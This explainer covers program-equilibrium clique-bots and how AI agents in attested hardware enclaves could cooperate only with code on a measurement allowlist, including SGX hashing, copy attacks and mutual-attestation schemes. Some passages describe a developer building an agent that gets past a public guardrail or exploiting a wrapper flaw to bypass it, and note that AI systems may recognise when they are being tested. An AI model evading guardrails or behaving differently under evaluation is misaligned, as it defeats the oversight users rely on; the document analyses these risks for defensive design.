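# Cooperating only with approved code: measurement allowlists between attested agents

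## Why would an agent cooperate only with code it recognises?

A measurement allowlist is a list of approved programs that a software agent checks before it cooperates with another agent. Both agents run inside special processor hardware that can prove to a remote party what code it has loaded. An agent that receives this proof cooperates only if the code is on its list. The method combines a game theory result from the 1980s, about programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, and a security feature that phones and cloud servers already use to protect keys and private data.

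### The dilemma

The game theory starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, which *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) illustrates with disk space. Two programmers, A and B, each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Each wants to use the other's space but would rather keep their own private. Opening the space counts as cooperating, and withholding it counts as defecting. The table lists A's payoff first.

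| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose A and B play once, and neither can see how the other will choose. If B cooperates, A earns 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A earns 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. A therefore earns one point more by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This makes mutual defection the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. Both players earn 0, though each would have earned 2 if both had cooperated.

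Handing the choice to a computer program changes nothing if the program stays hidden from the opponent. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models this case with programs whose input carries no information about their opponents, so choosing a program amounts to choosing a move.

### Programs that can read each other

In a program game, each party submits a program instead of a move. Each program receives the other's text as input and then plays the underlying game, called the base game, which here is the Prisoner's Dilemma above. The submitted programs form a program equilibrium if no party can gain by changing only its own program. Tennenholtz bases the idea on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare.

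The simplest program to exploit this is the clique-bot. The name comes from Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, and refers to the clique of identical programs with which it cooperates:

```
read other_program
if other_program == this_program then cooperate
else defect
```

If both parties submit a clique-bot, each copy finds a match, so both cooperate and each party earns 2. If one party instead submits any other program, P, the remaining clique-bot finds a mismatch and defects. P then earns 0 by defecting, −1 by cooperating, or an average between the two if it picks at random, so the party that deviated gets at most 0 instead of 2. The game is symmetric, so neither party can gain by deviating, and the pair of clique-bots is a program equilibrium.

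This proof does not depend on what P would have done. The clique-bot does not have to predict its opponent, so it avoids a problem that more ambitious programs face. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, pointed out that a program that simulates its opponent before choosing may meet an opponent that simulates it in turn, and then neither finishes. A comparison of two files always finishes. If the files match, the opponent will make the same comparison and get the same result, so the clique-bot can never be the only one to cooperate. However, it will not cooperate with a program whose file differs by even one extra space, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls it a "poor citizen" for this reason.

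Howard argues that a program could compare only the subroutine that plays the dilemma. Two programs could then differ in everything else and still recognise each other, much as twins share genes and remain separate people. This answers the objection that two players with the same program are really one player, so that no dilemma exists between them.

Mutual defection survives as an equilibrium all the same. If one party submits a program that always defects, no program that the other party could submit earns more than 0 against it, so a second always-defect program is as good a reply as any. Adding the clique-bot to the two fixed strategies shows both equilibria at once:

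| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Clique-bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | −1, 3 |
| **Always defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Clique-bot** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Nakayama, in *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, analyses this enlarged game with slightly different payoffs and finds exactly two equilibria, mutual defection and a pair of clique-bots. Of these two strategies, only the clique-bot is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a population of them resists invasion by a few players of another strategy. Howard imagined a tournament with five defectors and five clique-bots in which everyone plays everyone else once. With the payoffs used here, each defector totals 0, while each clique-bot collects 2 from each of its four copies and totals 8. Clique-bots have this advantage only when they meet copies of themselves.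 A single clique-bot among defectors earns the same as they do, and so do five clique-bots that differ from one another by a space.

Several people arrived at the construction separately. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) traces program games to four texts, by McAfee in 1984, Howard in 1988, Rubinstein in 1998 and Tennenholtz in 2004. McAfee's was an unpublished article, "Effective Computability in Economic Decisions". Howard learned of it just before the 1988 paper went to print and added a note saying so. Howard had started from Anatol Rapoport's argument that two fully rational players in the same situation must choose alike and should therefore both cooperate. Howard replaced the players with programs, which gave the vague notion of being alike an exact meaning, and printed a 37-line BASIC program that recognises its own listing.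 Rubinstein discussed such games in a section of a book. Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" and proved that programs can sustain a wide range of outcomes besides equal cooperation.

### Proving what code is running

Tennenholtz's two programmers hand their programs to one computer, which runs both and shows each to the other. Two companies with their own servers have no such computer. One of them can send the other the text of a clique-bot but run a program that always defects. If the recipient believes the text and cooperates, the sender earns 3. A recipient who foresees this will ignore the text, which leaves both parties playing the base game. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, name this as a general weakness of program equilibrium, because a party may be unable to inspect the code fully, or the other side may change it after the inspection.

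Howard's paper compares the problem to one in biology. Biologists have considered a gene that gives its bearers a green beard and makes them kind to anyone else who has one. A mutant with the beard but without the kindness would exploit the others. The clique-bot avoids this problem because it recognises others by the code that determines their behaviour. A file sent over a network doesn't give the same assurance, since the sender may be running different code. The parties therefore need a label that comes from the running code and that the machine's owner cannot forge.

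Processor makers sell something close to this. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a region of memory that the hardware isolates, which is meant to stop the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents. The isolation holds even against the operating system, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which lists Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA among the main designs. However, researchers have demonstrated attacks that infer an enclave's secrets from its timing and memory use.

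When an enclave starts, the hardware computes a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the enclave's initial code and data. A hash is a short string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same hash, any change to the input gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly construct a second input to fit a given hash. Two parties can therefore compare measurements instead of the whole listings that Howard's programs compared.

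Remote attestation lets an agent check the measurement of code running on a distant machine. That machine's processor signs a statement that an enclave with this measurement is running, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The agent checks the signature, then compares the measurement with its allowlist, the set of measurements of code it is willing to cooperate with.

An agent whose allowlist holds only its own measurement is a hardware version of the clique-bot. Longer lists also have precedents in the theory. Howard described a program that stores the source code of one specific other program and cooperates with that program as well as with copies of itself. Barasz and colleagues considered a clique-bot with a list of acceptable source codes, and warned that its author should include only programs that would cooperate back.

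### One encounter, step by step

In this example, two organisations have agents, A and B, that control access to their disk space. Each agent runs in an enclave on its owner's server, and only that enclave holds the key to its owner's disk. The exchange below follows the general pattern that *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) describes for existing hardware, with a game move added at the end.

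1. Each agent creates a new pair of cryptographic keys inside its enclave. It sends the other agent the public key and a fresh random number.
2. Each agent asks its own processor for an attestation. On Intel's SGX, the enclave technology that Intel introduced in 2015, the agent's report goes to a special "quoting enclave" on the same machine, which verifies the report and signs it with a key that no other software can use. The signed statement covers the agent's measurement, its public key and the random number it received.
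3. The agents exchange these statements.
4. Each agent checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. It checks that the random number is the one it sent, which rules out a recording of an earlier statement. It also checks that the public key belongs to whoever is at the other end of the connection, which stops a cheat from passing along a statement about somebody else's enclave.
5. Each agent looks up the other's measurement on its allowlist. If it finds the measurement, it cooperates by granting access to the disk. Otherwise it defects and the disk stays closed.

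If both agents run the same approved program, both lookups succeed and each organisation earns 2. If B's owner edits its agent to take disk space and give none, the edit changes B's measurement, A's lookup fails, and B's owner earns 0, as in the clique-bot proof. The placement of the disk key matters as much as the signatures, because if B's owner could open or close the disk from outside the enclave, the program A had verified would no longer control access to it.

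In mutual attestation, both sides of an exchange prove what code they are running. Ménétrey and colleagues describe a protocol for this on Arm chips that takes three messages. *AI Identity* (2026) reports on CrossGuard, a protocol that lets enclaves from different manufacturers, Intel and AMD, attest to each other. Speed is not much of an obstacle to running a language model this way, since Schlegel and Sun cite a slowdown of at most 7% for Nvidia's Hopper processors.

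### What such lists do today

Deployed systems use allowlists to decide who receives keys and data. In the usual sequence, as Ménétrey and colleagues describe it, a verifier compares a measurement with a list of reference values, and the other party hands over anything confidential only after a match. AMD's protected virtual machines can start without secrets, which their owners supply after attestation. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) mentions AI services that run a model inside an enclave to keep users' inputs and the model's weights secret. In all these cases, one side needs assurance before it hands something over, and neither side is choosing a move in a game.

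Allowlists for strategic cooperation between agents are mostly theoretical so far. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists trusted hardware among the devices that could let agents make binding commitments. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) comes closer to the clique-bot by proposing AI chips that their owners could bind to a set of rules for a fixed period, if another party binds its chips to the same rules. *NDAI* (2025), by Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, shows in an economic model that agents in enclaves could let an inventor reveal an idea to an investor without the risk of theft.

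In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) gave ten language models the inventor's role as seller, varied the evidence that the conversation was taking place in an enclave, and scored how much of the invention each model disclosed, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the prompt described no enclave and 0.45 when it merely asserted one. A passed attestation raised it only to 0.47, and a failed one cut it to 0.09. The average effect of a pass was small, but individual models reacted strongly in opposite directions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosing far more and GPT-4o far less. The attestation results were mocked, with no real enclave, and newer models may respond differently. Still, this variation between models is a good reason to leave step 5 to a few lines of ordinary code and not to a model's judgement.

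Some projects from 2026 and earlier resemble this kind of cooperation but do not base it on recognising code. In a draft that an individual contributor posted to the IETF, the internet standards body, in July 2026, agents sign records of each other's requests, actions and refusals but do not check code. In *AgentPrisonerDillema*, an ETHGlobal hackathon entry, five AI agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for cryptocurrency and attest to their decisions, but their strategies respond to past moves rather than each other's code.

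BuilderNet comes closest to a working case. It is a network of "block builders", the businesses that assemble transactions into blocks for the Ethereum blockchain. Builders ordinarily compete, and one that sees another's incoming transactions could profit at its expense. Blockworks' *Flashbots’ BuilderNet to address Ethereum block builder centralization* reported that the research company Flashbots launched the network with Beaverbuild and Nethermind. A reply in Flashbots' forum, *Questions about BuilderNet Block‑Building, Refund Rule, and TEE Guarantees*, explains that all operators run the same block-building logic, share every transaction and collaborate instead of competing. Attestation lets outsiders confirm that the operators run the right software. These rivals cooperate on the basis of recognised code, but they join a standing network instead of deciding at each encounter whether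 to cooperate. BuilderNet's current state is also unclear. Its *Verifiable system integrity* page describes every builder as running in an Intel enclave, but a notice elsewhere in the network's documentation reports that the builder nodes are running outside enclaves during a change to a new security model.

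## What does a measurement identify, and what does it leave out?

In the disk-space example, agent A cooperates because B's measurement is on A's allowlist. The check is simple, since a measurement on Intel's SGX is just a 256-bit hash. How much a match proves depends on what was hashed. For an AI agent, the hash may leave out the part that determines whether the agent cooperates.

### How SGX builds a measurement

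The operating system loads an SGX enclave into memory piece by piece, and the processor hashes the pieces as they arrive. Chen and Zhang (2020), in *MAGE*, describe the steps. The processor uses SHA-256, a standard hash function that takes its input in blocks of 512 bits. After each block it holds an intermediate hash, which it combines with the next block to produce a new one. Four instructions supply the blocks:

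1. ECREATE creates the enclave and starts the hash. Its block contains the instruction's name, the size of the enclave, and the size of the area where the processor saves the enclave's state during an interrupt.
2. EADD adds one page of memory, which is 4,096 bytes. Its block contains the page's position relative to the start of the enclave, its type, and its permissions, meaning whether the enclave may read, write or execute it. This step does not hash the page's contents.
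3. EEXTEND hashes the contents, 256 bytes at a time. Each call supplies one block with the position of those bytes and four blocks with the bytes themselves. A full page needs 16 calls, so together with its EADD block it contributes 81 blocks.
4. EINIT supplies a last block, which contains the total number of bits hashed, and produces the finished measurement. Only then can the enclave run.

The machine's owner controls the operating system and so can load anything, but cannot hide what was loaded, because the processor computes the hash.

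The measurement depends on the order in which pages are added, because each block changes the intermediate hash that the next block is combined with. If the owner adds the same two pages in the opposite order, the enclave's memory ends up identical but its measurement is different. The measurement also depends on page permissions, so adding write permission to an execute-only page of code changes it. This is useful to a verifier, since a program that can overwrite its own code may behave differently later.

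An SGX measurement is a stricter test than the comparison of listings in Howard's program. Two enclaves with identical code have different measurements if one owner reserves more memory or sets up an extra thread. The measurement also covers initial data, including any allowlist stored there, which is circular if the list has to contain the enclave's own measurement. The hash does not depend on the machine, its owner, the time of launch or the enclave's absolute address in memory, because all positions are relative. The same enclave file therefore gives the same measurement on every SGX machine, so A's owner can work out the right allowlist entry in advance.

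### What other systems measure

SGX isolates part of an application. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Nitro Enclaves, which Amazon offers in its AWS cloud, run an image file containing a Linux kernel and the application. The table compares the four, using Intel's TDX specification of September 2025, AMD's specification of January 2025 and AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*.

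| System | What the launch measurement covers | Other values in the attestation | Developer's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Initial pages of the enclave, with their order, positions and permissions | Data chosen by the enclave, such as a public key | Hash of the key that signed the enclave |
| Intel TDX | Initial pages of the virtual machine | Four run-time registers, plus configuration and owner IDs | Signer's identity, on versions that support it |
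| AMD SEV-SNP | Initial pages of the virtual machine, with their order, types, addresses and permissions | 256 bits supplied by the host | Optional signed block naming the expected measurement |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | The image file, with separate hashes for the kernel and the application | Hashes of the parent machine's ID and its access role | Hash of the certificate that signed the image |

On TDX, the launch measurement alone identifies little. It covers the pages present at launch, which typically hold a virtual BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine. Intel notes that most of the code and data load later, so two virtual machines could share a launch measurement and run different agents.

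TDX provides four run-time registers to cover software that starts after launch. Each register starts at zero. When software inside the virtual machine adds a value x to a register that holds R, the new value is SHA384(R ‖ x), the hash of the two values joined together. No program can set a register to a value of its choice, so a program that starts late cannot erase the record of what started before it. An allowlist for TDX agents has to cover these registers as well as the launch measurement, and it relies on each stage of the start-up to hash the next stage before running it.

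AMD's firmware hashes the contents of each page, then hashes the result together with the previous digest and the page's type, address and permissions. But the host can insert pages of an "unmeasured" type, for which the firmware records the type and address but enters zeros in place of the hash of the contents. A party that recomputes the digest can confirm that such a page exists, but cannot find out what the host put in it.

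Amazon's system reports its hashes separately, so a verifier can require a particular application and ignore the machine it runs on, or do the reverse. If the owner starts an enclave in debug mode, all of these hashes are zeros, and AWS warns that such attestations are useless as proof. An allowlist with an all-zero entry would admit any program running in debug mode.

### The code or the developer's key

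An SGX attestation carries two hashes. MRENCLAVE is the measurement, and MRSIGNER is the hash of the public key that identifies the developer who signed the enclave. An allowlist could hold either kind, but a list of key hashes gives much weaker protection in a game between rivals.

Suppose A's allowlist contains the hash of B's owner's signing key. B's owner writes a program that always defects, signs it with that key and runs it. A's lookup succeeds, so A cooperates and earns −1, while B's owner earns 3. The signature is like the green beard in Howard's biological example, because a defector can carry it as easily as a cooperator. Listing a key makes sense only if A's owner trusts the holder never to sign a defector. Chen and Zhang rely on code hashes for a similar reason. In the cases they consider, an enclave's user and developer are separate parties, and a user who trusts the developer's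 key accepts every enclave the developer signs.

AWS recommends rules based on the signing certificate because they keep working when the image changes, whereas a rule based on the image's hash would reject the new version.

AMD's optional "ID block" ties a signature to one exact image. The virtual machine's owner signs a block that contains the expected launch digest, and the firmware reports an error at the end of the launch if the actual digest differs. This prevents the host from using the signature for another image, but the key holder can sign a block for another image at any time.

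### What an AI agent loads after launch

A code hash is the stronger of the two, but even an exact match leaves several things open when the program is an AI agent:

- The system prompt, which contains a language model's standing instructions, may arrive after launch, as may any other configuration.
- The model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, may also arrive after launch. They may even stay on the servers of an outside company that the agent queries over the network.
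- Messages, documents and search results reach the agent for as long as it runs, and the same code can act differently on different inputs.
- The measurement is the same whether the owner runs one copy of the program or a hundred.

The enclave's isolation does not close these gaps. It prevents outsiders from altering the code after launch, but as Lanckriet, Busi and Devriese point out in *πRA*, the code can still change itself. This matters for agents that write and run their own programs.

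Measured code can close some of the gaps by checking what it loads. If the program contains the hash of the correct weights and rejects any other file, a match on the program also covers the weights. TDX offers a similar method for configuration. The Linux kernel documentation (2025) describes a 48-byte configuration ID that stays fixed once the virtual machine exists. A SHA-384 hash is 48 bytes long, so the host could put the hash of a prompt there, and the measured code could refuse to load any other prompt. Neither method works for a model on someone else's server, because the enclave can verify that it has reached the right company but cannot measure the model that answers.

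*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* describes a working system that deliberately leaves part of the agent unmeasured. A guardrail is software that screens an agent's inputs, tool calls and answers. Developers may falsely claim to use one, and users cannot check because developers keep their prompts and other agent details secret. The researchers therefore put a public guardrail inside a wrapper program running in an AWS enclave. The attested measurement covers the wrapper and the guardrail. The developer's private agent loads afterwards, and everything it sends or receives passes through the wrapper.

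When the agent gives an answer r to a question x, the wrapper obtains an attestation that contains the measurement and Hash(x, r). A user who checks both values knows that the published guardrail code was running and that it handled this question and this answer. The researchers tampered with the guardrail's code 10 times, the attestation 100 times and the answer 100 times, and the checks detected every attempt.

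However, much of the system's behaviour came from outside the enclave. The agent called OpenAI's GPT-5.1 through an outside service, and the guardrail called its own model, Llama Guard 3, the same way. The measured code specifies which services it calls and how, but the researchers leave users to decide whether to trust those services. In one version, where the agent decides when to request an attestation, the hash covers only the answer, so a user can confirm that the answer went through the guardrail but not which question it was answering.

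The researchers warn against reading or advertising their proof as a proof of safety. In their test, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe content. Because the guardrail is public, a malicious developer can also study it and build an agent that gets past it. For example, a financial news agent could present a valid proof and still mislead its users. A flaw in the wrapper would be worse, since the unmeasured agent might use it to run commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail altogether. The researchers suggest letting developers load only prompts that cannot execute as code.

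This restriction protects the guardrail, but it would not protect a partner in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because one sentence of plain text can tell an agent to defect.

### Why an unmeasured prompt undoes cooperation

A theorem by Duclaux and colleagues covers this case. It concerns undetectable deviations, which are changes in the behavior of one party's program that the other party's program cannot observe.

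Write τ(P) for what the opposing program observes about a program P. In the original program game, τ(P) is the full text of P. Between attested agents, τ(P) is P's measurement, assuming that the attestation is genuine. A party has undetectable deviations if the following holds for every program π it might submit, every observation μ its program might receive, and every move x. There must be some program ρ that meets two conditions:

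- τ(ρ) = τ(π), so the opponent cannot distinguish ρ from π.
- ρ plays x when it receives μ.

By the theorem, if both parties have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the base game. "Pure" means that the parties do not pick their programs or moves at random. Being able to inspect programs therefore adds no pure equilibrium outcomes to those of the base game.

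The proof takes any pure program equilibrium and shows that neither party could have chosen a better move:

1. Suppose programs π₁ and π₂ form the equilibrium and play the moves a₁ and a₂. Let x be party 1's best reply to a₂ in the base game.
2. Party 1 has undetectable deviations, so there is a program ρ that looks the same as π₁ to party 2's program and plays x in this situation.
3. If party 1 submits ρ, then π₂ receives the same input as before and still plays a₂. Party 1 now earns the payoff of x against a₂, which is the most that any move can earn against a₂.
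4. The original pair was an equilibrium, so switching to ρ cannot have raised party 1's payoff. The move a₁ must already have been a best reply to a₂.
5. The same argument applies to party 2. Each move is a best reply to the other, which makes the pair a Nash equilibrium of the base game.

Every pure Nash equilibrium of the base game is the outcome of some program equilibrium, because each party can submit a program that ignores its input and always plays its move in that equilibrium.

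Suppose A and B both run an approved wrapper that loads a secret prompt after launch and asks a language model whether to open the disk. If both prompts recommend cooperation, each owner earns 2. But B's owner can replace the prompt with one that tells the model to refuse. B's measurement stays the same, so A's lookup still succeeds and A opens its disk. B's owner then earns 3 and A's owner earns −1. A's owner can do the same. Mutual defection is the only pure Nash equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so by the theorem both owners end up with 0, even though each agent has correctly verified the other's code.

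One unmeasured prompt is enough to cause this, because steps 1 to 4 use only party 1's undetectable deviations. Duclaux and colleagues state this one-sided result separately. If only B's prompt is unmeasured, B must play a best reply in any pure equilibrium, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma the best reply is always to defect. A's owner would earn −1 by cooperating with a defector but can guarantee at least 0 by submitting a program that always defects. Mutual defection is again the only possible outcome, even though everything about A can be inspected.

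The theorem applies only if the unmeasured part can produce either move on any input. This condition fails when each program's full text is visible, because each observation then fits only one program, which cannot both cooperate and defect on the same input. It also fails if the measured code makes the decision. For example, the wrapper might look up the other agent's measurement and open the disk on a match, without consulting the model. B's owner could then write any prompt without affecting the move, and mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium again.

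This works when cooperation is a single action that a few lines of code can perform. It is much less useful when the model has to make many judgements to cooperate, such as which findings to share during a joint research project. The other side then has to check the prompt and the weights too. Hashing them into the attestation does not help by itself, because A's owner cannot tell from the hash of an unread prompt whether the prompt is cooperative. Someone A's owner trusts has to read the prompt, which conflicts with the secrecy the guardrail system was designed to preserve.

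A's owner might instead test B before dealing with it. Duclaux and colleagues use black-box testing, in which the tester sees only how a program responds to chosen inputs, to show how deviations can be undetectable, since a party can change its program's behaviour on every input outside the test set. Testing therefore deters cheating only if the program cannot distinguish the real interaction from a test. They connect this to AI systems' ability to sometimes recognise when they are being evaluated.

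### How many copies are running

Even if the measurement covers the prompt and the weights, it does not show how many copies of the agent exist. Lanckriet and colleagues found that this permits a "copy attack" in MAGE, Chen and Zhang's method for letting a group of enclaves attest to one another. Their analysis used a mathematical model of programs that exchange attested messages. The original MAGE paper had not mentioned the problem.

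Their example is a program R that sends the number 5 the first time it is asked and 6 every time after that. A client asks R for two numbers and checks the attestation on each reply. The client's author believes two 5s can never arrive, and has written the client to run forever if they do. An attacker starts a second copy of R. The client receives its first number from one copy and its second from the other, and both are 5. Both attestations are valid because both copies run the right code.

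Copies are harmless in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between clique-bots, because a clique-bot remembers nothing and each copy makes the same comparison. They become a problem when a program's promises depend on its memory. Suppose B's approved program offers each partner one terabyte of disk space and stops accepting partners once it has promised the ten terabytes its owner has. If the owner starts three copies, each counts from zero, and together they can promise thirty terabytes. A program that refuses to deal with anyone who has cheated it has a similar weakness, since a new copy has no record of past cheating.

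Two parties can prevent the attack by agreeing on a secret session key before they exchange anything else, for example through the Diffie-Hellman method, which creates a shared secret over a public connection. Only the copy of R that took part in this agreement has the key. The client accepts a second number only under the same key, so the number must come from the same copy, which sends 6. The disk-space agents can get the same protection from the public keys they create inside their enclaves, provided they use those keys for the whole exchange.

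Session keys between pairs do not solve the problem for a group. Lanckriet and colleagues extend their example with two intermediaries, Q and Q′. Each gets a number from R, adds 2 and passes the result to a client. With a single copy of R, one intermediary gets 5 and the other gets 6, so the client receives 7 and 8. An attacker who runs two copies can connect Q to one and Q′ to the other, so that the client receives 7 twice. Session keys between each intermediary and its copy of R would not prevent this. Every session would be sound, but Q and Q′ could not tell that they were talking to different copies.

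The owner who promises thirty terabytes exploits the same gap, since every partner has a secure session with a genuine copy of the approved program. To discover the deception, the partners would have to compare the public keys of their copies. On AWS they could also compare the attested IDs of the parent machines, which would expose copies on different machines. Lanckriet and colleagues suggest a key exchange that includes the whole group, or a table in every program that lists the other members' public keys, but describe these solutions as non-trivial. Both are also hard to apply when the partners do not know of one another, and an owner who approaches each partner separately has no reason to introduce them.

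## How can a program recognise a list that includes itself?

Suppose the disk-space agents A and B run different programs, and each owner wants its agent's allowlist to include the other agent's measurement. If the lists are part of the measured data, the owners cannot finish either program, because each needs the other program's measurement first. Apache Teaclave's *Mutual Attestation*, a documentation page for a platform built from many enclaves, describes this as a problem of build order, since neither enclave can be built first.

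### Why the hashes never settle

The owners could try to start with a blank list. A's owner builds A with no entries and gets the measurement a₁. B's owner inserts a₁ into B, giving B the measurement b₁. A's owner then inserts b₁ into A, but this changes A's measurement to a₂, so B's entry is now wrong. Correcting it changes B's measurement to b₂, which makes A's entry wrong, and so on without end. An agent whose list contains only itself has the same problem, because inserting its own measurement changes that measurement.

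The process would stop only if the owners happened on two hashes that fit each other. With 256-bit hashes, a search would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, far beyond any computer.

In *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem*, Imamura (2026) points out that the regress occurs only when the references form a loop. If A lists B, B lists C, and C lists nobody, the owners can build C first, then B, then A. But two agents that cooperate only after checking each other always form a loop.

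### How a clique-bot refers to itself

The clique-bot in a program game seems to face the same difficulty, since it compares its opponent with `this_program`. No program can contain a complete copy of its own text, because the copy would have to contain another copy. But a program can compute its own text while it runs. Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine, and a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 guarantees that the same trick works for any behaviour a program could have. Here is a complete clique-bot in Python, which receives its opponent's text in the variable `other`:

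```
data = 'data = %r\nme = data %% data\nmove = "C" if other == me else "D"'
me = data % data
move = "C" if other == me else "D"
```

The program stores only part of itself and computes the rest. The first line stores a text with a gap, marked `%r`. The second line fills the gap with a quoted copy of that text, which produces the full three-line listing. The third line compares this listing with the opponent's.

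The program could also hash `me` to get its own hash without storing it. Agents in enclaves can similarly avoid the circularity by getting the expected measurement after launch.

### Exact copies need no list

If both agents run the same program, the processor can replace the quine. Agent A requests an attestation of itself and compares the measurement in it with the one in B's attestation. If the two are equal, A cooperates. This is the most direct hardware version of the clique-bot, and it needs no stored hash. Chen and Zhang mention an earlier protocol that used the same comparison to clone a system between two machines with identical security chips and software.

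The agent must get its own measurement from the processor, not from its owner. Otherwise B's owner could run the approved program but give it a false value for its own measurement. B's comparison would then fail and B would defect, while A would correctly identify B as a copy of itself and cooperate. B's owner would earn 3 and A's owner −1.

In *SRAS*, Tian, Shen and Li (2024) describe a working system they built on this principle at Intel. It lets several organisations confirm that one another's enclaves are sound without handing the checking to an outsider. Each organisation runs its own copy of the same open-source checking enclave, and the copies accept one another because their measurements are equal. The copies must also apply the same rules, which the organisations negotiate beforehand and load as data. Each copy therefore includes a hash of its rules in its attestation, and the others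 compare it with the hash of their own.

Agents with different jobs can use self-comparison if their owners merge the programs. The merged program contains the code for every role, and a setting at launch selects one. The agent includes its role in its attestation, so the other agent can check it too. But as Imamura notes, an attested role is informative only if the code fixes the role at launch, acts on it and reports it truthfully, so somebody has to read the code to confirm that it does.

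Merging also makes each program larger, since every agent carries code it never uses. In *Secure Distributed Applications the DECENT Way*, Zheng and Arden (2020) object that this does not scale to applications with many parts. At the time, SGX left enclaves only about 90 MB of usable memory.

### Finishing one another's hashes

Chen and Zhang's MAGE lets different programs recognise one another without merging them. SGX hashes an enclave's memory in order, so anyone who knows the intermediate hash at some point and everything after it can compute the final hash without knowing what came before.

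MAGE uses this as follows:

1. The developers write their programs without any list. Call the content of program i Cᵢ.
2. They run the SGX hashing procedure over each program and stop at the end of Cᵢ, before the closing step. This gives one partial hash per program.
3. They put all the partial hashes into one table and add an identical copy of the table to the end of every program.
4. When an agent needs the measurement of program j, it takes the j-th partial hash from its own table and continues the hashing over its own copy of the table.

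The method rests on this equation, in which A stands for the shared table and not for an agent:

H(Cᵢ ‖ A) = H(H(Cᵢ) ‖ A)

As before, ‖ joins two pieces of data. The left side is the measurement that the processor computes when it loads program i followed by the table. On the right, the inner H(Cᵢ) is the partial hash, and the outer H means resuming the calculation from there and feeding in the table, not hashing the partial hash as new data. For N programs, the table is A = H(C₁) ‖ H(C₂) ‖ … ‖ H(C_N).

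The loop disappears because a partial hash depends only on a program's own content. The developers can compute all the partial hashes before the table exists. Adding the table changes the finished measurements, which nobody has to store, but not the partial hashes.

For example, a toy hash could start from 0 and, for each number in the input, multiply the current value by 3, add the number, and keep the last two digits. Program 1 has the content 4, 1, and program 2 has the content 2, 5.

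| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 4, 1 | 2, 5 |
| Partial hash | 3 × 4 + 1 = 13 | 3 × 2 + 5 = 11 |
| Shared table | 13, 11 | 13, 11 |
| After the table's first entry | 3 × 13 + 13 = 52 | 3 × 11 + 13 = 46 |
| After its second entry (the measurement) | 3 × 52 + 11 = 167, so 67 | 3 × 46 + 11 = 149, so 49 |

To find program 2's measurement, program 1 takes 11 from its table and feeds in the table's two numbers. It gets 46 and then 49, which is the value the hardware reports for program 2. It never needs program 2's content. Program 2 starts from 13 in the same way and gets 67.

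Suppose program 2's owner changes its content to 2, 6. The partial hash becomes 12 and the measurement becomes 58. Program 1 still computes 49, finds a mismatch and defects. Correcting the table inside program 2 does not help its owner, because the measurement then becomes 59. With a toy hash, the owner could quickly find a different program that gives 49, but nobody can feasibly do this with SHA-256.

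A real table entry also records how many bytes the partial hash covers and where the table sits in memory, since the finished measurement depends on both. Each entry takes 48 bytes, so one 4 KB page of memory can hold 85. For a group of up to 85 programs, MAGE adds about 62 KB to each program: 4 KB for the table and about 58 KB for the code that calculates the measurements. In Chen and Zhang's test on a laptop, deriving one measurement took about 21.7 microseconds.

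The time grows with the length of the table but not with the size of the other program, which the partial hash already covers. A table for 10,000 programs would take 472 KB. For groups of that size, Chen and Zhang suggest keeping the table outside the enclave and storing only a hash of it inside.

The table must also be the last thing SGX hashes. Intel's standard software loads it earlier, so every machine that runs MAGE needs a modified loader. An alternative that works with the standard loader keeps in ordinary storage a copy of whatever comes after the table. The table holds a hash that the agent can use to check that copy.

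Lanckriet and colleagues have since proved that programs using MAGE are as secure as they would be if mutual recognition were built in, provided that extra copies of a program do no harm. *Cerisier* (Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof for a mutual attestation example modelled on MAGE. The proof covers an abstract processor with its own attestation instructions, not SGX itself.

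### Storing source code instead of hashes

A MAGE table lets an agent compute what the other program's measurement should be, but it does not show what that program does. Imamura replaces the partial hashes with source code. A tool takes a group of programs that refer to one another and gives each the same block of data. Each program can use this block to reconstruct the exact source of every program in the group, much as a quine reconstructs its own source.

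The next step depends on what the hardware measures. If it measures the source file, as it can with a Python script, the agent hashes the reconstructed text to get the expected measurement. If it measures a compiled program, the agent must first compile the other's source inside its own enclave, and every byte that affects the measurement must match the deployed version. Ordinary build tools often produce different bytes because they insert timestamps or fetch the latest version of a library, so the method needs tools that avoid such variation.

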